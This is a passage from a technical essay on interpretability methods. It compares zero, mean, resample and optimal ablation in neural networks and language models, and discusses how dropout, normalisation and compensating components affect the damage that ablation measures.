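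A better explanation is that zero was already a common value. Every layer except the last used rectified units, which often output zero. Suppose such a unit outputs 10 for one image in ten and zero for the rest, so its mean is 1. Zero ablation changes its output only on that one image, while mean ablation changes it on all ten, adding 1 on nine and subtracting 9 on the tenth. The mean squared change is still slightly smaller for mean ablation (9, against 10 for zero ablation), so a linear next layer would do better with the mean.

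The comparison between zero and mean ablation changes when a researcher ablates many units at once, as Morcos and colleagues did. Suppose a layer has 100 units, each of which outputs 10 on about a tenth of images and zero on the rest, for a mean of 1. Zeroing 50 of them leaves about five active and 95 at zero on any one image, which resembles the pattern an ordinary image with few features produces. Setting those 50 to their means instead leaves about five units at 10, 50 at 1 and 45 at zero. No image produces that pattern, so training has not shaped how later layers respond to it.

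Morcos and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it can be distinguished from one based on dropout. If it is right, zeroing should have the greatest advantage for units that are rarely active and no advantage for attention heads, whose outputs are weighted sums without rectification and are almost never zero. If the advantage instead comes from familiarity with dropout, it should be larger in a network trained with dropout than in a matched network trained without it, even for units that are equally active in both.

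### How normalisation can hide a loss

Zero ablation can also look mild because of the final normalisation, to which Rushing and Nanda traced part of the self-repair they found.

At this step, the model divides the residual stream by a scale S, which is proportional to the stream's length (the square root of the sum of its squared values). An ablation changes the scale from S to S′. If a researcher ablates a last-layer head in a Pythia model, where only the normalisation can respond, a token's logit changes by

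(S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔD

Here "logit" is the token's original logit, and ΔD is the change in the head's direct effect, measured with the original scale. Without normalisation, the logit would change by ΔD. But if the ablation shortens the stream, S/S′ is greater than 1, and the model amplifies the other components' contributions.

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, of which the head contributed 0.3, and zeroing the head makes S/S′ equal to 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.3 = −0.006. It stays almost the same even though no other component carries the missing information or has changed its output. This can happen in a model that was never trained with heads missing. If S/S′ were 1.05, the logit would rise by about 0.4.

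The loss is easier to see in the correct token's lead over its rivals, which determines the probabilities. If a rival token has a logit of 10 and the head contributed nothing to it, the rescaling raises it to 10.2. The correct token's lead then falls from 5 to 4.79. That drop is about two thirds of the head's contribution, while the correct token's own logit hardly changes.

Rushing and Nanda measured the scale for one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, which they chose because it shows the effect well. As in their survey, they used the 2% of tokens on which the head's direct effect was largest. Resample ablation made the scale smaller on 90.66% of these tokens, mean ablation on 98.75%, and zero ablation on all of them. Zero-ablating another last-layer head sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been contributing to it.

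Geometry can explain this order. Suppose the rest of the stream has length 10, and the head adds a vector of length 2 at a cosine of 0.25 to it. The squared length of the whole stream is then 100 + 10 + 4 = 114. Zero ablation leaves 100, so S/S′ is √(114/100), or 1.068. Resampling puts in another vector of length 2. If that vector is unrelated to the rest of the stream, it adds 4 to the squared length, and S/S′ is 1.047. Mean ablation puts in an average of many outputs, which is usually shorter than a single output. If the average has length 1 and is also unrelated to the rest of the stream, S/S′ is 1.062, between the other two values.

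Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, but they consider this figure rough because they had to cap extreme values. For one last-layer head in GPT-2 small, zero, mean and resample ablation changed the normalisation scale by similar amounts, while for another, zero ablation changed it more than the other two did.

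Ordinary dropout preserves each number's average but multiplies its average square by 1/(1 − p). Dropout on the layers' outputs therefore makes the stream slightly longer on average during training, so it doesn't prepare a model for a shorter one. To remove the effect of the final normalisation from a measurement, researchers can keep its scale at the original value while they ablate, as Rushing and Nanda recommend. If zero ablation still does less harm than resampling, the final normalisation doesn't explain the difference.

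### Three ablations on one scale

The three ablations also change a component by different amounts, so the damage they do is hard to compare. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) put all three on a single scale in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They had four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, judge statements as true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed in only one attribute, which made one true and the other false.

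In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried much of the verdict. Giving these neurons their activations from the partner statement removed 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the correct answer. Ahmad and colleagues call them the core. If a core neuron has activation a on the current statement and a′ on its partner, the midpoint is m = (a + a′)/2 and the contrast is Δ = a′ − a. Replacing the activation with a value v then gives a dose of

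λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron as it was. A dose of 0 puts it at the midpoint, where it no longer distinguishes the two statements, and a dose of −1 gives it the partner's value. If a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, like the signal in the earlier worked example, the ablations give these doses:

| Replacement | Value put in | Dose, true statement | Dose, false statement |
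|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 or 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Resample, donor of the same class | 3 or 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Resample, donor of the other class | 1 or 3 | −1 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −2 | 2 |

Mean ablation removes the signal here, while resampling leaves it unchanged or reverses it. Zero ablation moves the value for both statements past the one that normally means "false". The three methods can therefore do different amounts of damage in the same network, even if training noise had no effect on it.

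With real activations and a reference set split equally between the two classes, mean ablation gave doses near 0 on average. But when a pair's two activations were close together, dividing by the small contrast produced a large dose, with an absolute value of up to 5.1. Ahmad and colleagues calculated the doses for two of the heads in GPT-2 small that copy the correct name. Mean ablation gave doses outside the range from −1 to 1 on 8% of sentence pairs for one head and 40% for the other.

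### A standing response or a switch

Ahmad and colleagues used the scale to study how later components respond when the core loses its signal. They measured a component's contribution by giving it the activation it has on the partner statement and recording how far the lead of the correct answer fell. They did this with the core held at the same dose for both statements. Between doses of −1 and 1, the contribution E followed a nearly straight line:

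E = b + γλ

The slope γ is negative if the component contributes more as the core's signal gets weaker. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, 52 negative and 16 positive. Ahmad and colleagues call the 52 with negative slopes counterweights. They fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested it at ½ and −½. The median error was at most 9% of the component's range of responses.

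They repeated the test on GPT-2 small with the name task, varying the dose on two name-copying heads. Ten heads from the published account of this task are in later layers, where the change can affect them. Seven of these followed the law, all with negative slopes. The copy-suppressing head 10.7 had the steepest slope, −0.886, about seven times the size of the next. The five backup heads among the seven had slopes between −0.018 and −0.127.

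From this they argue that compensation is always active. On their account, a counterweight opposes the core in proportion to the core's signal, and an ablation removes this opposition, so no mechanism has to detect damage and switch on. The weights partly support this account, because components whose input weights were better aligned with the core's output had larger slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models.

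A negative slope doesn't show whether a component has a source for the answer other than the core. A component with b = 0 and γ = −0.5 lowers the correct answer's lead by 0.5 in the intact model and contributes nothing at a dose of 0. If another component has b = 0.6 and the same slope, its contribution rises from 0.1 to 0.6. Both make up for 0.5 of the loss, but only the second still supports the correct answer without the core. At a dose of 0 the core has the same activation for both statements, so this support must rest on information that arrived by another route. Redundancy therefore requires a positive b, and researchers testing for it should report b as well as the slope.

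Dropout gives a network no obvious reason to develop pure opposition. Suppose the core adds 2 to a logit and a counterweight subtracts half of whatever the core adds, leaving 1. If dropout with p = 0.1 acts on the core's output, the total is 0 on a tenth of the passes and 1.11 on the rest. A core that added 1 without a counterweight would produce the same totals. The opposition therefore gives no protection against dropout unless a second source supplies part of the answer.

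The straight lines are also evidence against the idea that these components learned to recognise a missing signal, but only within the range of doses the lines cover. In the worked example with two copies and familiar zeros, the downstream unit changes its behaviour only when a value falls below the normal range. It would therefore show no change at doses between −1 and 1, but would respond at −2 or 2, the doses that correspond to zero ablation. Ahmad and colleagues did test doses down to −7, where the responses levelled off, but they did so by exaggerating the difference between the two statements, not by setting the core to zero. They acknowledge that their results don't rule out a component that is inactive in the intact model and becomes active only under ablation.

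The law is approximate. A curved fit predicted the held-out doses better than a straight line did, so the response appears smooth but may not be exactly linear. Ahmad and colleagues studied only one task in the four larger models and chose components whose output weights promote or suppress words about truth, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold elsewhere. In GPT-2, leaving the intact model out of the fit changed which heads passed the test.

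Ahmad and colleagues also found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked, well below Rushing and Nanda's rough figure of 30%. The two results are compatible because Ahmad and colleagues replaced the core's activation with a realistic one, which need not reduce the norm of the residual stream, and measured the responses of particular components rather than the repair of a whole head.

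### The best constant replacement

To limit the harm from misleading replacement values, Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least damage on the test inputs. They prove that no other total ablation can do less damage. The damage from resampling, for example, is an average over many fixed replacements, so it can't be lower than the damage from the best of them.

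They compared the methods on GPT-2 small, using the name task. They ablated each attention head and MLP separately and measured how far the model's predictions moved from the intact model's. For the median component, optimal ablation, which uses the best constant, did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Zero ablation was therefore the most harmful of the other three methods, and mean ablation the least.

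GPT-2 was trained with dropout. If dropout had trained the model to handle a zeroed component as a missing one, zero should have been close to the best constant, but it was the worst of the three common replacements for the typical component. This fits the kinds of dropout in GPT-2, which rarely remove a whole component, except for focused heads. A median over all components could easily hide a few heads for which zero works well. Dividing the damage from zero ablation by the damage from optimal ablation for each head would show whether focused heads have lower ratios.

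Judging by these medians, resampling did about 1.9 times as much harm as mean ablation. The worked example predicts a factor close to this, two, for a linear response, so the difference between the two methods needs no special explanation.

Zero ablation also ranked the importance of components differently from the other methods. Li and Janson compared each method with counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement from the same sentence with different names and so changes little else. The rank correlation with counterfactual ablation was 0.59 for zero ablation, 0.83 for both mean and resample ablation, and 0.91 for optimal ablation.

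In the worked example with two copies and familiar zeros, the best constant for optimal ablation is zero, which does no damage. With one copy, no constant can bring the damage below 1. The result of optimal ablation therefore includes the benefit of any response to zeros that the network learned from dropout, but researchers can still tell a good fallback from a second copy if they know how well the network could do by guessing. Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust the constant step by step. This search could miss an isolated good value at zero, so researchers should test zero separately.

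Like mean ablation, optimal ablation can preserve information that all the test sentences share, such as the need for a name. The model may therefore depend on a component's average output even if these ablations do little damage.

### When zero and mean ablation agree

The choice of replacement matters less in some experiments. Li and Subramani identified the components that five recent language models use for each of six tasks, including addition, the name task and multiple-choice science questions. They removed each task's set of components by zero ablation and measured the drop in accuracy on all six tasks. They then repeated the experiment with mean ablation, averaging over altered inputs that call for a different answer.

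Across 180 combinations of model, task and ablated set, the accuracy drops under the two methods correlated at 0.97 for sets of heads and MLPs. For sets of individual MLP neurons, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on how Li and Subramani chose the neurons. It rose to at least 0.97 when they included only neurons that were important on three quarters of the examples instead of half.

Zero and mean ablation also did similar damage on average, which a high correlation alone doesn't show, since one method could always cause twice the drop of the other. Li and Subramani took the accuracy drop from removing the chosen heads and MLPs, subtracted the drop from removing a random set of the same size, and divided the difference by the model's original accuracy. With one method of choosing heads and MLPs, the result was 0.56 for zero ablation and 0.59 for mean ablation, and with the other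 it was 0.11 and 0.14.

These figures are compatible with the large differences in GPT-2. Li and Janson removed one component at a time and measured every change in the predictions, whereas Li and Subramani removed many components together and counted only wrong answers. Once a model has lost the components it needs for a task, it is likely to answer wrongly whichever value replaces them. Similar accuracy after heavy ablation is therefore poor evidence that a network handles zeros and means in the same way. A better test would use small ablations and a continuous measure, such as the correct answer's lead over the alternatives.

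The experiment is still useful for comparison with older models. Developers of recent language models often omit dropout, and in these five models zero ablation had no advantage over mean ablation. If the same experiment on GPT-2 showed a clear advantage for zero ablation, training noise could plausibly explain it, but so could other differences between the models.

### Whether a language model can detect dropout

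A network can respond specially to zeros only if it can distinguish them from ordinary activations. In *Language Models Recognize Dropout and Gaussian Noise Applied to Their Activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues tested this ability in four models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families. They disturbed the activations on one sentence of a prompt, at the output of every attention layer and MLP, by applying dropout with the usual rescaling or by adding Gaussian noise (random numbers from a normal distribution). The prompt then asked the model about the disturbance.

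When only one of two sentences was disturbed, all four models identified it with about 80% accuracy or more, and the two Qwen models reached 100%. When the prompt asked a different question, such as which sentence was about dogs, they still answered correctly more than 95% of the time at moderate strengths of disturbance, so they weren't just choosing the disturbed sentence whatever the question.

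Naming the type of disturbance was much harder. Only the largest Qwen model showed signs of doing so without examples, and it strongly preferred the answer "dropout". It correctly identified dropout on over 96% of dropout trials, but Gaussian noise on at most 15.5% of noise trials. When the prompt called the two types "masking" and "jitter", it identified the noise on up to 89.6% of trials. With nine labelled pairs of examples in the prompt, its average accuracy was above 70%. Swapping the labels in the examples made it less accurate, which suggests that it already associated the words with the right disturbances. The Llama and Olmo models improved only slightly with examples.

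According to their technical reports, none of these models was trained with dropout or Gaussian noise. Large models can therefore carry information about zeroed activations through to their output without having been trained on them. This makes it more plausible that models trained with dropout learn a response to zeros, because training could build on a signal already present. It also means a model that detects zeros wasn't necessarily trained with dropout. Fornasiere and colleagues leave open whether models trained with dropout or noise recognise it better.

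The experiment also tested whether models could detect zeros scattered through every layer, not whether they could compensate for a missing head or MLP. It didn't include mean or resampled values. If models found resampled activations much harder to detect than zeros, that would support the argument that a network can't easily learn to cope with resampling. The Gaussian noise can't replace this test, because it produces values that ordinary inputs may never produce.

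### What each pattern of results supports

In a network trained with dropout or layer dropping, zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation together support more specific conclusions than any one of them alone.

| Result | Conclusion it supports | Other causes to check |
|---|---|---|
| Zero does little harm, mean and resample do much more | The network copes with zeros in particular | The component often outputs zero, or normalisation amplifies the rest |
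| Zero, mean and resample all do little harm | Practice with zeros isn't the whole explanation | The component has a small role on these inputs, or the replacements keep what the task needs |
| Zero does more harm than mean and resample | Training noise hasn't made this zero harmless | The network needs the component's average output |
| All three do much harm, the best constant does little | The replacement values mislead later layers | The best constant keeps information that all the test inputs share |
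| All four do much harm | The rest of the network doesn't make up for the loss | Copies may exist that later layers can't use |

If zero ablation does little damage but mean and resample ablation do more, researchers don't have good evidence of redundancy, no matter how small the damage from zeros is. They should check how often the component outputs zero on ordinary inputs, and repeat the ablation with the normalisation scale held fixed. If neither check explains the difference, the most likely explanation is that training with zeros made the network tolerate them. Comparing it with a matched network trained without dropout or layer dropping could confirm this.

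Little damage under all three ablations is better evidence of redundancy, but researchers still need to show that the component was doing something on the test inputs, for instance by measuring its direct effect. They then need to find the same information elsewhere in the network, either by also ablating the suspected copies or by checking that a later component still supports the right answer at a dose of 0.

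The typical component in GPT-2 small fits the third row, since zero ablating it hurt performance on the name task more than mean ablation or resampling did. If the model tolerates mean ablation of such a component, exposure to zeros during training is a poor explanation, even though GPT-2 was trained with dropout. A focused head could still be an exception, so researchers should classify each component by its own ablation results rather than by the model's training history.
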